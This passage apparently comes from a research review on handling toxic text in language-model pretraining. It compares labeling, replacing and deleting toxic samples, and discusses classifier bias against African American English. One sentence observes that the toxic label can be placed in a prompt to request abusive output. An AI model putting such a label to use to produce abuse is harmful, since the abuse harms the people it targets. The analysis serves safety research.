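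The results for recognition are less favorable to labeling. On four tests of identifying offensive posts, INST improved scores by 1.3% over ordinary pretraining, but replacing the toxic samples improved them by 2.5%. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST was slightly ahead, with a gain of 12.7% compared with 11.5%. In a separate comparison, deleting toxic documents without replacing them lowered recognition by 8%. The smaller corpus may therefore explain some of the damage that other studies attribute to a lack of hostile text. But the 8% loss comes from one pair of small models and is surprisingly large for a filter that deleted only 2.5% of the documents.

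Labeling depends on an accurate classifier. Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective, which often misclassifies harmless African American English as abuse. A model trained on its labels might avoid the dialect whenever a developer asked for non-toxic text, though the dialect would still be in its training data. Anyone who can put the toxic label in a prompt can also use it to request abuse. For this reason, Chen and colleagues prefer to filter out weapons knowledge, which a labeled model would still learn and might reveal. Labels are meant to let the model keep knowledge such as how neighbors quarrel.
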